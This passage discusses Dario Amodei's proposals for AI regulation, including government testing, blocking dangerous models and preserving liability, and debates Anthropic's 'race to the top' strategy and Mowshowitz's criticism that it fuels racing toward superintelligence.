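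Amodei's November proposals meet some of this criticism. He wants the law to require embedded evaluators and testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and to let the government block unacceptably dangerous models. Karpf had called for tougher enforcement of firms' liability for harm, and Amodei wrote that obeying new AI laws should not protect a company from being sued. He also wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas (both passages are quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A firm that wanted only weak rules would be unlikely to ask for all this, though large companies can usually bear the cost of strict rules more easily than small ones.

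Amodei defends Anthropic's commercial success as part of its approach to safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also wrote that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people choose to work there because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A competitor might therefore adopt a waiting period to attract researchers, without trusting Anthropic any more than before.

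Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's effort to stay in front leads others to race towards superintelligence as well. Anthropic's rivals would have trouble telling whether it wants the lead to improve the industry or just to win, because it would train and sell the same models either way.
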